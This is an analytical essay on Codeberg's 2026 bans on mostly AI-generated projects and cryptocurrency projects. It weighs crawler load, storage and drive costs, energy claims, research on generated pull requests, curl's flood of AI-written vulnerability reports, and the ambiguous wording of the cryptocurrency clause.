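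For each page, the server checks its database to confirm that the repository exists and the visitor may open it, then finds the right commit, unpacks the file, colors the code and fills in names and dates. Websites usually save work by keeping copies of popular pages, but a crawler mostly requests pages that nobody has opened before. At a tenth of a second each, these 38,000 pages, all for one small program, would take about an hour of computing. A clone leaves out the bug reports, so a company that also wants those discussions needs the website, but twenty pages would be enough.

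Smaller hosts have the same problem. Esposito, in *How I protect my forgejo instance from AI Web Crawlers*, described a personal server that went down twice under thousands of requests for individual commits. The crawlers had ignored robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away.

Codeberg used to block the crawlers' address ranges, which protected it for days at a time. Then more crawlers began to use residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary people's home connections. By June 2025, Codeberg was seeing addresses that made only about two requests a day, too few for a rate limit to catch. Another free-software project had a similar flood in August 2026, when its defenses challenged at least 141,090 requests from 136,393 addresses in about four hours.

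Codeberg's next defense was Anubis, a program that makes the visitor's browser do a small calculation before it opens a page that takes the server a lot of work to produce. A person rarely has to do this, while a crawler working through millions of pages has to use a lot of electricity on it. At first most crawlers couldn't do the calculation at all, but moelf's *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis* relayed Codeberg's report that they had learned to. The calculation can't be very hard for a company with a data center, because an old phone must be able to do it too. A configuration mistake had left the pages behind Anubis out of Codeberg's address blocking, and Codeberg got some relief by including them.

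These defenses also burden ordinary users. They need a browser that runs JavaScript, and blocking an address range to stop crawlers shuts out everyone else in it. Codeberg admits that its limits now interfere with legitimate work, and that its developers build defenses when they would rather build features. Users also can't easily tell whether a defense or a fault is causing an error. In *Ai-BOT protection issues*, a thread on the forum for the router software OpenWrt, one user blamed anti-crawler measures for errors on the project's Git server, but a reply mentioned a recent problem at the server's data center.

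Kissaki, who posted Codeberg's announcement to another forum, wondered why Codeberg doesn't require a login for some pages. Visitors without an account could still read the current code and each released version, but not the full history. This would hide most of the 32,000 file pages in Mara's case from them. Kissaki called losing public access to the history a big loss. Another participant, litchralee, thought members would probably have to vote on such a step, and warned against believing that the July changes had solved the problem.

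The ban does not solve the server load from crawlers, which collect handwritten code too. A site with little generated code may even attract more crawlers, because it offers better training material. The ban could reduce the load a little, because the number of pages grows with the number of commits. A project with 10,000 commits from an agent gives a crawler far more to fetch than one with 200. If the larger project left, its pages would go too, but crawlers would still fetch the rest of Codeberg's repositories.

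### Projects with many builds and few users

The complaint about "ghost projects" is closer to what the rule covers. For each build, a machine typically starts a clean environment, downloads the code and its libraries, and deletes everything afterward, so the next commit repeats the whole process. Because the machines are shared, other people's builds may have to wait. A person who programs in the evenings might trigger five builds a night, but an agent can upload a small fix every few minutes until morning.

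Release files take up disk space even when nobody downloads them. If Mara's program has versions for twelve kinds of computer, at 60 MB each, one release takes 720 MB. A release every night for a year would take 263 GB. In October 2024 Codeberg estimated that all its data would fit on a 12 TB drive, and this one project would have taken up about 2 percent of that drive.

Storage costs Codeberg more than the price of one large drive, because it needs fast drives to serve thousands of people reading files at once, and it keeps several copies of the data and a backup elsewhere. Deleting a file from a repository doesn't free the space, because the history still contains it. Even after a developer rewrites the history, Codeberg keeps the removed data for about 30 days in case someone needs it for a code review.

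Codeberg wrote that some projects with one developer and almost no users use at least as many resources as its largest community projects. It didn't say how many such projects there are, how many of them are mostly AI-generated, or what share of the load they cause. A member tried to ask about this at the assembly and got an answer about crawlers. SourceHut also described vibe-coded projects as outliers in resource use but gave no figures.

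In earlier posts, Codeberg attributed its server problems to causes other than generated projects. In October 2024 it blamed a week of slowness and downtime mostly on pirated content, excessive crawling and other illegitimate traffic. It had found encrypted personal backups among its largest repositories, and said it didn't know what many of the others were for. In June 2025 it reported that container images and software packages used a lot of storage, more than their owners had expected. That November, Codeberg's database was slowing down every few days, and Codeberg was rewriting queries that seemed to trigger the slowdowns.

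That doesn't refute the complaint, because coding agents improved a great deal between late 2025 and July 2026, and the people who run the servers can see things that outsiders can't. But in a forum thread about the vote, badmin asked whether Codeberg had ever had a problem with such projects, since the worst offenders would probably choose GitHub. Codeberg could answer that by publishing how much storage and build time its hundred heaviest projects use, with a rough note on how each was written.

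### Limits that ignore who wrote the code

In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026) suggests that a host such as Codeberg should write rules about resource use if it wants to stop abusive consumption.

Codeberg's members decided on storage quotas in May 2023, but the software couldn't enforce them until Forgejo added the feature in late 2024. Codeberg planned to apply them gradually from May 16, 2025, but held back once it saw how many legitimate accounts were over the limits. In June 2025, it switched the quota on but left it set to "unlimited". By July 2026, its rules told users to ask before going over the limits.

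A nightly release of Mara's program would exceed the 1.5 GiB limit for packages and attachments on the third night, whether she or an agent had written it. Codeberg makes people apply for access to Woodpecker, its CI/CD service. If Jonas runs 120 builds a day for fifteen users, Codeberg can refuse him, ask him to build less, or tell him to connect his own computer to run the builds, which Forgejo allows. A moderator doesn't have to work out who wrote his code in any of these cases. The informal guideline against disproportionate resource use is similar, but it compares a project's use with what its people could have made by hand.

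Quotas work only because most people use a small fraction of their allowance. The defaults add up to about 2.4 GB per account, so 200,000 full accounts would need 480 TB, forty times what Codeberg stored in 2024. In the thread about the vote, urushitan argued that a host can estimate how fast handwritten code will grow but not how fast generated code will. If LLMs lead ordinary users to fill their allowances, Codeberg would have to lower the limits for everyone, including people who write code by hand. This is a better argument for the AI-code rule than the ghost projects are, though it depends on growth that Codeberg hasn't documented.

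Codeberg called the human effort of reviewing exceptions the main obstacle to its quotas. It planned to grant most exceptions automatically, based on signals such as the age of an account, the popularity of its projects and its owner's contributions elsewhere. Those signals would be fairly good at identifying a large new project with one developer and no users. Deciding whether a project is "mostly" generated also takes human effort, probably more, because disk usage doesn't show how a project was made.

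Another participant, FizzyOrange, proposed charging users what their hosting costs. Codeberg refuses payment for extra storage or builds because it wants free projects to have equal chances whatever their owners can afford. It could make an exception for generated projects, but the members would then be selling a service they voted to stop providing. spartanatreyu suggested cloud storage for throwaway projects and put the price of keeping 100 GB in Amazon's cheapest archive at about $1.20 a year. That works for a project nobody will open again, but strangers can't browse an archive like that or report bugs there.

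### Drive prices

Codeberg reported that a type of drive it had bought for €700 "some years ago" now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. It didn't name the model, so outsiders can't check the price.

SourceHut also blamed AI for sharply rising hardware costs, but gave no prices. Codeberg added that only the largest cloud companies have reliable supply agreements, so the rising prices endanger other operators. It also said that more expensive computers and smartphones are turning personal computing back into a luxury.

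Codeberg counted 1,691 paying members in its 2026 budget post. If each paid the ordinary minimum fee, Codeberg would collect about €40,600 a year before donations. One drive would take less than 2 percent of that at the old price and about 9 percent at the new price of €3,700. In 2025 Codeberg bought two 8 TB drives to keep up with demand. Two drives at the new price would use up the minimum annual fees of 308 members.

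Sourceware, another volunteer host of free software, recently paid $6,195.31 for a server, nearly all it spent that year. A single drive at Codeberg's new price costs more than half that amount.

Codeberg owns its hardware, so it pays the higher prices only when it replaces or adds something. It also gets good machines as donations, such as the server it put into service in 2025, which replaced a damaged machine and had more than twice the memory. But it can't rely on donors to supply the right drive as soon as an old one fails.

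The AI-code rule has no effect on the price of drives, because AI companies won't buy less memory for their data centers when a project moves from Codeberg to GitHub. The rule can only reduce the number of drives Codeberg needs. If mostly AI-generated projects took up a tenth of its storage, removing them all would save one drive in every ten it would otherwise have bought. Each drive saved is now worth €3,700, up from €700. Higher prices also make it more worthwhile to remove old backups and unused packages, which may well take up more space than the generated projects.

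### Electricity and water

As part of its environmental argument, Codeberg blames data centers built to train LLMs for higher electricity and water bills, noise and dirty air nearby. It cites Frankfurt, where it says data centers "already now consume 40% of the local electricity" and their operators want to meet further demand with fossil fuels.

The figure is about right. Ember's *Grids for data centres* puts the share in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt at 33 to 42 percent in 2023. Frankfurt's share is far above Germany's. Data centers used about 4 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 by Ember's count, and Öko-Institut's *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* gives about 5 percent, or 26 terawatt-hours a year.

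But the Frankfurt figure is weak evidence about LLMs, because it is from 2023, only a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the city's data centers had been growing for much longer. Frankfurt has one of the world's largest internet exchanges, DE-CIX, where networks pass traffic to each other, and companies want their servers nearby. Energiesysteme der Zukunft, a project of the German science academies, reported in slides on the city's power grid that computing capacity there had nearly doubled in ten years. In 2021, the research institute Borderstep described a years-long boom in large German data centers and named demand for cloud services as one cause. Digitales Hessen (2025), a publication from the surrounding state, also notes a high share of colocation, in which many companies rent space for their own servers.

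The claim about fossil fuels has better support. Clean Energy Wire's *Data centres in Germany planning own fossil fuel plants* (2025) reports that operators want to build their own plants because connecting to the grid would take too long. One supplier in Cologne put the wait at 10 to 15 years. According to the International Energy Agency, a data center takes only one or two years to build and tends to be near a city whose grid is already strained. AI will add to that strain. Öko-Institut compiled forecasts that the world's data centers will use twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. Codeberg gave no figure or location for its claim about water.

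SourceHut made the climate case at greater length. It argued that AI takes up much of the new green electricity that other industries need, and compared AI's planned demand to India's, without giving a date. It also called LLMs an extremely inefficient way to write software. They may be, but SourceHut didn't compare them with a person writing the same program on a computer that runs for weeks.

Critics who accept all of this can still doubt that a hosting rule helps. Ronacher counts energy use among the serious questions about LLMs but thinks they are becoming part of how people make software. By the time a project reaches Codeberg, the data center has already used the electricity to write it. If Jonas moves the project to another host, he will keep using the same agent. The rule saves energy only if it persuades him to use LLMs less. Even then, he could stay on Codeberg with a large program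 that is 40 percent generated, which may have taken far more electricity than the small bank script that the clause forbids.

SourceHut responds that people should act through the institutions they control, because individual choices like taking shorter showers won't stop climate change. On this view, a host refuses generated code as a boycott and hopes others will follow. This position is coherent and fits SourceHut's near-total ban better than Codeberg's ban on mostly AI-generated projects.

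Codeberg has more direct control over the electricity its own machines use. It prefers used servers, partly to avoid the emissions from making new ones. In late 2025 it was considering running builds on old hardware powered directly by solar panels, for the four to eight hours a day when the sun is strong enough. If each took five minutes, Jonas's 120 daily builds would keep one such machine busy for ten hours.

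## The claim that generated code harms collaboration

In its announcement, Codeberg describes free software as a social phenomenon built on sharing and mutual learning. Its broadest argument is that LLMs have started a "vicious cycle" that makes collaboration less and less rewarding.

Tomás and Mara can show how the cycle is supposed to work. Before LLMs, Tomás would probably have found Mara's photo renamer, put up with its faults and fixed a bug in it. Now an agent can write him a renamer in ten minutes, so Mara never hears about the bug. Strangers also send her generated pull requests that take longer to review than to make. She starts to suspect every newcomer, including those who wrote their changes by hand, and enjoys the work less. Contributing to her project becomes less pleasant, so more people generate their own tools.

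Some of these steps have much better support than others:

| Step | Evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing a private tool becomes cheap | Observed |
| Fewer people improve shared tools | Mostly conjecture; people ask fewer public questions but send more pull requests |
| Generated contributions cost more to review than to make | Observed, but the extra cost varies a lot |
| Contributors trust each other less | Many maintainers say so, but there are few measurements |
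| Collaboration pays less, so more people work alone | Conjecture |

The first step is hard to dispute. Baumann and colleagues collected agent sessions from open-source developers, and the share in which the agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent in eight months.

### Whether people stop improving shared software

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument that AI use weakens shared software. It cites research showing that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, by about 25 percent within six months. It also describes Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Tailwind's downloads kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80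 percent.

Their economic model explains why this could matter. A developer puts resources into writing a program, finds out how good it is, and releases it if the return will justify the work of packaging and maintaining it. The return comes from users who read the documentation, report bugs or discover paid services, and so bring the developer money, reputation or job offers. Someone who uses the program through an AI agent benefits without providing any of that return.

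In the model, AI therefore lowers the cost of writing software but also takes attention away from the people who write it. If *v* is the share of use that goes through agents, the developer's return per user falls to 1 − *v* of its old level. In Koren and colleagues' example, *v* is 0.7, so the return falls by 70 percent, while the cost of writing software falls by only about 12 percent. The return could fall by no more than about 11 percent without reducing the number of developers who start projects.

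In the long run, the number of shared programs also falls by 70 percent, to 1 − *v* of its old level. With one set of the paper's preferred values, the formulas also show average quality falling by 5 percent and the benefit to users falling by 36 percent, even though agents make each program easier to use.

This outcome depends on developers earning their return only from direct users. If at least 84 percent of that return came from other sources, such as grants and company contracts, as many developers would start projects as before. If only developers used AI, while everyone else still used programs directly, the model predicts more projects and higher average quality.

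The model supports Codeberg less than the paper's title suggests, because it leaves out collaboration and gives every program a single developer. Koren and colleagues expect that larger teams would soften the result only slightly. The model can explain why someone might stop publishing software, but it can't show that people stop improving each other's programs. It also predicts fewer shared programs, while Codeberg complains of too many. Koren and colleagues' main proposal is for AI companies to pay maintainers based on how much their software is used, much as Spotify pays musicians.

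Large projects are still receiving contributions. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared activity in 294 popular GitHub projects in 2025 with a forecast based on the previous two years. Pull requests were 6.8 percent above the forecast, while new issues, which include bug reports, were 8.1 percent below it. The drop in issues could mean that people are reporting fewer bugs, but the evidence is weak because the researchers also found a change in issues when they tested their method on an earlier date as a check.

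Individual projects can also still attract newcomers. Version 8.22.0 of curl, a data-transfer program built into phones, cars and televisions, had 85 contributors, 55 of them new, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026).

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied much smaller projects, whose developers had saved their AI chats alongside the code. In 608 of them, the average number of code contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7 after the first saved chat, but the typical project had one contributor both before and after. A check on 114 larger, older projects showed no such increase. Their activity rose briefly after the first chat and then declined, which gives some support to Codeberg's worry about software that never develops further.

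AI use was heaviest in small projects with few contributors. That matches Codeberg's image of a "development team of none", but AI may not have driven anyone away, since people who already work alone have more use for an agent.

### What generated pull requests cost to review

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who review code. Most did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited change, an explanation that fit the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to make up for them. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, call this a tragedy of the commons because the sender saves time by using up shared attention.

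The extra work per change may be modest. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. The larger problem is how quickly changes can be made. Suppose Tomás used to spend three hours on a change that took Mara 30 minutes to review. Ten changes took him 30 hours and her five. If an agent cuts his time to five minutes a change and her time rises by 11.8 percent, ten changes take him 50 minutes and her more than five and a half hours. He can now easily send ten a day, which is more than she can review.

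Figures on acceptance look better for AI. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects merged 71.5 percent of them, including 82.6 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex but only 43.0 percent of those by GitHub's Copilot. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared pull requests made with Claude Code with human ones. Projects accepted 83.8 percent of the Claude Code requests and 91.0 percent of the human ones, after similar review times. Most rejections were due to the project's circumstances, such as someone else having already made the change. The study used 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 projects, according to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026). *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that the human ones came from the same authors and projects.

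That makes the comparison fair, but the senders were people who already contributed to those projects, and Codeberg's complaint is mainly about strangers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, shows how much this difference matters. Maintainers rejected 94 percent of 47 fixes from accounts with no connection to the project. Projects that had previously merged over 90 percent of agents' pull requests accepted 84 percent of the new ones, while projects that had merged at most 40 percent accepted 33 percent.

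A merge also doesn't prove that anyone checked the code. In the most welcoming projects, 97 percent of merged Codex fixes had no third-party review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests are reviewed less often than those written by people, though the gap is narrowing. High acceptance rates may therefore largely reflect developers approving their own agents' work.

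Afroz and colleagues come closer to measuring the load from outsiders, although they couldn't tell which pull requests were generated and had no unaffected projects for comparison. Pull requests exceeded the forecast by about 520 a week, or fewer than two per project. Only about 25 of the extra pull requests came from one-time contributors, and the rest came from repeat contributors. This doesn't look like a large increase in pull requests from outsiders, at least on average and up to the end of 2025.

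The change for one-time contributors was that maintainers merged 18 percent less of their work than the forecast implied, a drop of about nine percentage points. The quality of the work may have fallen, or maintainers may have become less patient, which would hurt genuine beginners. Losing their code would matter little at first. In an older study that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors were 49 percent of the people in popular projects but made under 2 percent of the commits. But some beginners become regular contributors, so turning them away could leave projects with fewer regulars later.

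Beginners' mistakes used to be useful too. Mentors quoted by Afroz and colleagues could once tell from a patch what had confused its author, and help. They can't do this with generated patches, and one mentor complained of "doing free work for robots". This is probably the best evidence for Codeberg's claim about mutual learning, though it comes from messages on a mentors' mailing list, not measurements.

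### The reports that overwhelmed curl

curl has the best-documented case of a maintainer buried in generated submissions. These were security reports rather than code. curl used to pay people who found vulnerabilities, and in 2025 many sent long, convincing LLM-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The valid share fell from about one report in six to one in twenty or thirty, according to Afroz and colleagues.

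The Linux news site LWN reported that Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl shut down the reward program on February 1.

The reports then improved, and by April the confirmed share was back at about 15 to 16 percent, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of the same post. Nearly every report now showed signs of AI use, and the volume had doubled. On one Thursday in May, 18 reports arrived in 24 hours. Stenberg noted in *Daniel's week* (May 18, 2026) that two years earlier this had been two months' worth. In *The pressure* (2026), written later that month, he said that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024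 rate and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". He was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July and went back to reviewing pull requests that had been waiting. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the break possibly curl's best decision in a long while, though it didn't end the flood of reports. The October 14 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious, and since October 26 curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public so that others can help assess them.

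Codeberg's description of "low-effort, LLM-generated contributions" fits the reports curl received in 2025 much better than those it received in 2026. Accurate reports can be more work for a maintainer than worthless ones, because each real flaw needs a patch and a public notice, but they make curl safer for its users. Curl's case strongly supports the claim that maintainers' time is now the bottleneck, and it counts against the idea that generated work is mostly junk.

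### Software that never had a community

Important free software has often depended on one person. By January 2026, Stenberg had made 20,000 of curl's 37,604 commits, or 53 percent, and chardet has long depended on Dan Blanchard. Both projects have had other contributors, and Codeberg's informal guidelines would probably protect them because they have a history and users. But a new project has neither, and nobody can tell which one-person projects will matter in ten years.

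Most public code never attracts anyone. Koren and colleagues count about 125 million GitHub repositories, of which 10.32 million, or 8 percent, have ever received a star, which people use to bookmark a project or show that they like it. Developers have long used forges to store homework, experiments and abandoned ideas. Codeberg partly concedes this by tolerating scripts that would have had no community "even if they were not LLM-generated". Its complaint must be that LLMs greatly increase the amount of such code. This is plausible, but Codeberg has published no count.

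AI can also do some of the work that a lone maintainer has nobody to share with, such as writing tests, reproducing bugs and doing first checks of incoming changes. In a survey by Afroz and colleagues, 48 percent of 229 open-source practitioners said they were likely to use AI for those first checks. The AI-code rule allows such help. But if Mara finds no human helpers and lets an agent write most of the new code, her program can end up mostly generated. A maintainer with twenty volunteers is less likely to need that much help, and having a community would make the project safer under the guidelines anyway. The rule is therefore hardest on people who couldn't find collaborators.

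### Suspicion as a cause of concealment

Codeberg blames LLMs for mistrust, both because people hide their use of AI and because others accuse innocent contributors of it. Critics can reply that hostility to AI causes much of this mistrust. Tomás has a strong reason to hide that an agent wrote his four lines if Mara will reject them unread, but none if she will judge them on their merits. An accusation also does less harm when the accused can admit to using some AI and keep contributing.

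curl's experience supports this reply only in part. Reporters stopped admitting AI use once they saw that it counted against them, but many were also sending false reports for money and would have had reason to lie anyway. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found more disclosure in projects with explicit AI policies. Most such policies allow AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI*, examined 281 of them and found that 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9 percent forbid it, while 48.8 percent require disclosure. A clear rule can evidently encourage honesty if honest people may still contribute.

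Some of the mistrust would remain under any policy. Mara would still want to know whether Tomás understands his change, and she can no longer judge that from a polished description. But Codeberg's rule adds to the mistrust by giving developers another reason to hide AI use. Because there is no reliable detector, moderators will sometimes have to rely on the same suspicions that Codeberg deplores.

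### Whether a hosting rule reaches the problem

Removing mostly generated projects does very little to prevent unwanted contributions to other projects. A stranger needs only an account and a copy of Mara's repository to send her a generated pull request. If she wrote most of the program by hand, the copy is mostly handwritten too, so the clause allows it. Some people who publish generated projects probably also send generated pull requests, and a few of them may leave Codeberg over the ban, but nobody has measured the overlap.

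The rule doesn't make private tools harder to write either. If Tomás can't publish his generated renamer on Codeberg, he can keep it on his laptop or put it on GitHub, and neither choice would get him to go back to fixing the bugs on Mara's list. Keeping it private could even prevent some collaboration, since Codeberg itself says people can start working together around very small shared tools.

The rule could help visitors to Codeberg more. Someone looking for a photo renamer may find thirty, of which two have a maintainer who understands the code. If most of the others went elsewhere, the visitor would find a good one sooner and have more reason to report bugs. This benefit depends on developers obeying the rule, because moderators don't plan to look for violations systematically. A label showing when a maintainer last answered a bug report would also help visitors, and it would expose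 abandoned handwritten projects too.

Codeberg's informal guideline against users who violate other projects' AI policies addresses unwanted pull requests much more directly. It would let Mara forbid generated changes while another maintainer welcomes them, and repeat offenders could lose their accounts. The clause that members approved doesn't include that guideline. Maintainers also want practical tools. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 73 percent were likely to tighten automatic tests, and 71 percent were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without a review. Codeberg could build such tools into Forgejo, along with limits on how many pull requests a new account can open. Those limits would also slow down a beginner who writes many changes by hand, so each project should be able to turn them off.

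## The ban on cryptocurrency projects

The members changed the Terms of Use a second time through pull request 1254, "Disallow cryptocurrency projects". A cryptocurrency is digital money whose users keep its records jointly, without a bank. Most cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, keep these records in a blockchain, a ledger with copies on many computers.

The title describes a ban on a whole kind of software, but the text is less clear. Users must not share "Content that harms the reputation of Codeberg, such as cryptocurrency related projects". Codeberg could use this rule to remove every wallet program on the site, or only fraudulent ones.

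### The clause and the reasons for it

Codeberg added the cryptocurrency ban to an existing rule against content that expresses hatred or encourages violence toward a person or group. The placement is odd, because someone who sells a worthless coin cheats people without necessarily hating them. The rule on AI-generated code is a separate point in the Terms and includes its reasons, while the only reason in the cryptocurrency clause is reputation.

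*I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, by the developer マリウス, dates the AI-code clause to June 29 and the cryptocurrency clause to July 2. マリウス minded the cryptocurrency clause more, and the wording about reputation sounded to them like a cover for having neither a solid reason nor a record of bad cases.

The proposal offered more than the clause. traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects* reproduces the discussion under the pull request, where a commenter quoted the sentence "These domains are strongly associated with fraudulent activities and high-risk investments". SourceHut had used the same words in 2022 to justify its own ban. The commenter also tried to open a linked forum thread about taking a stance against cryptocurrency but got an error page, probably because only members can read that forum.

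Fraud is a serious reason for the ban. Even マリウス grants that cryptocurrency may have produced more scams than almost any other area of software. A respected host can make a scam more convincing, because buyers may trust a coin more if they see its code on a nonprofit's website. However, nobody in the thread named a project on Codeberg that had cheated anyone. Investment risk is a weaker reason, since people can also lose a lot of money using a program for trading shares.

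Codeberg could already act against a fraudulent project. Its terms as of March, quoted by Dr_Jeff (2026) in *Per the service's terms, you may not express negative opinions about them*, let it suspend any account used for activities that harmed the association or its services, "directly or indirectly", even if the terms didn't list those activities. In the title, Dr_Jeff treats this as a ban on criticizing Codeberg, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention criticism. Broad wording about harm had evidently worried people before the vote on cryptocurrency.

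Codeberg gave no written vote count for the clause. The pull request's author announced the result with "This has passed" and an image. Codeberg's July 23 announcement didn't mention cryptocurrency. The clause needed a simple majority, so the result shows only that more members voted for it than against it.

### Two readings of "such as"

The ban could mean that all cryptocurrency projects harm Codeberg's reputation, so none may stay. It could also be read more narrowly, as removing only projects that do harm its reputation and naming cryptocurrency as an example of a field where such projects are often found.

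Ordinary English allows both readings. A landlord who forbids "substances that clog the drains, such as grease" means all grease, but one who forbids "noise that disturbs the neighbors, such as music" probably doesn't mean music the neighbors can't hear. The music rule is the better comparison if, as seems likely, some cryptocurrency projects do Codeberg no harm. But the pull request's title and the borrowed sentence about "these domains" favor the broad reading, because they treat the whole field as the problem.

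In the thread, a participant named defnull argued for the narrow reading, in which the clause covers only projects that harm Codeberg's reputation by scamming people or doing something similarly shady. Another participant replied that the title plainly contradicted this and that SourceHut, Codeberg's model, had banned the whole category. The objector apologized after a third participant, dpk, confirmed defnull's interpretation, but still found it bizarre that users had to search a discussion to learn what a rule meant. The presidium then referred readers to defnull's comment for the interpretation.

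The narrow reading is therefore the official one, but under it the clause adds very little to the terms. defnull conceded that scam projects would have broken the terms before the change too. Some members who voted to "disallow cryptocurrency projects" presumably wanted to ban more than Codeberg already did, and a later presidium could adopt that broader reading without changing the text.

Codeberg could settle this by inserting "fraudulent" before "cryptocurrency". During the vote, a commenter asked for the words "but not limited to", to make clear that other content could also harm Codeberg's reputation. The proposal's author answered that the text had already gone out to voters, that the presidium or the board could make small clarifications afterward, and that the spirit of the vote made this point clear anyway. Someone else asked for a definition of "cryptocurrency-related", but the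 author did not reply before announcing that the proposal had passed.

Most people outside the thread heard the broad version of the rule. Posch reported a ban on cryptocurrency-related projects. In *Haskell on Codeberg*, the organizer of a shared space for Haskell projects warned that some of them would need another host because of Codeberg's stance on LLMs and cryptocurrency. Someone in the privacy forum thread *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects* read defnull's explanation and concluded that the rule was extraordinarily badly worded, because its text didn't match that explanation at all. A developer who relies on the broad version will take a harmless wallet elsewhere, so the clause can keep out many projects that the presidium doesn't want to remove.

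### Cases from the thread

Commenters tested the wording on real and imagined projects. The likely results are:

| Project | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| General hash library | May stay | May stay |
| Library for Bitcoin's signature curve | Doubtful | May stay |
| Wallet for people under sanctions or repression | Must go | Probably may stay |
| Voting app with its own currency | Must go | Probably may stay |
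| Coin sold with false promises | Must go | Must go |

A developer in the thread, stevenj, listed hash libraries among the things that might count as "cryptocurrency related". A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Bitcoin depends on hashing, but so does Git, which identifies every commit by its hash. stevenj's own toolkit for CBOR, a compact data format, might also count, because the cryptocurrency Cardano uses that format heavily. stevenj concluded that the only safe course was to assume Codeberg opposed cryptography in general, and decided to leave.

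That conclusion goes too far, because few people would call a hash library a cryptocurrency project. A supporter of the ban mocked the idea that Codeberg would next forbid SHA-256, a common hash function. But stevenj had a point about the word "related", which has no obvious limit, and nobody answered the request for a definition.

Elliptic-curve libraries, which let a program sign a message so that others can check who sent it, are a harder case. One commenter pointed out that hardly anything except cryptocurrencies uses secp256k1, the unusual curve that Bitcoin's inventor chose. A library for that curve alone is related to cryptocurrency in any normal sense of the word. But the same commenter noted that the curve is also in the standard library of Zig, a programming language that is one of the best-known projects on Codeberg. Moderators would have to decide how much cryptocurrency code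 makes a project "related" under the broad reading, but not under the narrow one, because a signature library doesn't cheat anybody.

The strongest objection in the thread concerned wallets, programs for holding and sending cryptocurrency. traeai reproduces a comment about a transgender opponent of the war, stuck in Russia, who buys hormones with Monero. A friend gets around internet restrictions with a foreign server paid for in USDT, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. SourceHut had listed illicit trade and sanctions evasion among its reasons for a ban, and the commenter replied that both can keep ordinary people safe under a hostile government.

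This objection works against the broad reading, which would remove the wallet no matter who used it. The investment argument also hardly applies to someone who changes money into a dollar token for an hour to pay a bill. But a ransomware gang can use the same wallet, so under the narrow reading, the outcome depends on whether moderators judge a project by its developers' conduct or by what some of its users do. defnull's examples suggest that moderators would judge the developers' conduct, which would let the wallet stay. Before defnull commented, a developer of privacy software for at-risk groups had concluded that Codeberg would no longer host the software.

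DirectDemocracy, an electronic voting app already on Codeberg, has its own currency, the drachma. Its developer says the drachma loses value over time by design, so nobody can get rich by hoarding it. Members receive a daily basic income in drachmas as a reward for civic work, and the system adjusts the amount each day for inflation. DirectDemocracy would secure its ledger with a lottery that needs very little computing, whereas Bitcoin makes computers compete by running enormous numbers of calculations.

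The broad reading clearly excludes DirectDemocracy, even though its design avoids most of what the proposal's supporters objected to. The narrow reading probably allows it for now. A moderator can't tell from a description whether an unfinished currency will work as its developer promises, and promoters of fraudulent coins also claim noble aims. It would be sensible to leave the project alone unless somebody used false claims to sell drachmas. The developer had picked Codeberg for its ethical stance and ruled out GitHub.

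Larger cryptocurrency projects had less to lose from the ban. On June 21, TheBlueMatt (2026), in *Migrating Off GitHub*, urged Bitcoin's developers to leave GitHub because of outages and unexplained bans. Two related projects, rust-bitcoin and LDK, were already moving to their own server running Forgejo, the software Codeberg uses. They don't have to accept Codeberg's terms, but someone has to maintain the server, which is a lot of extra work for a person writing a voting system alone.

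### Why the presidium closed the discussion

The presidium locked the thread over "apparent brigading by users from external sites". Brigading is when people from elsewhere swamp a discussion as a group. Shortly before, a participant had noted that the thread had been posted to Hacker News, a large technology forum, and suggested locking it to avoid a flame war. That participant wasn't a member of Codeberg e.V. and wasn't sure the ban was a good idea.

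Some of the comments were plain abuse, and volunteers have no duty to host it. Still, a link on a popular forum doesn't prove that anyone organized an attack. Forgejo marked almost all the commenters as first-time contributors, but the label only means that they were new to that repository. A longtime Codeberg user whose project was at risk would also get the label, and supporters of the ban and defnull did get it.

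The presidium stressed that the membership had made the decision and that any unhappy member could propose reversing it at the next assembly. That option doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether a particular project may stay. The presidium's guidance on that question is now at the bottom of a closed discussion.

### SourceHut's ban of 2022

SourceHut announced its ban on October 31, 2022. In *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*, DeVault (2022) said that cryptocurrency had few or no legitimate uses and mostly served get-rich-quick schemes and crime such as ransomware. He argued that such projects exploited people in economic hardship, wasted energy and electronics, exposed new victims to scams and damaged SourceHut's reputation. He thought the basic idea of blockchain might be useful, but he included blockchain projects in the ban "for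 the time being" because most projects marketed that way had the same faults.

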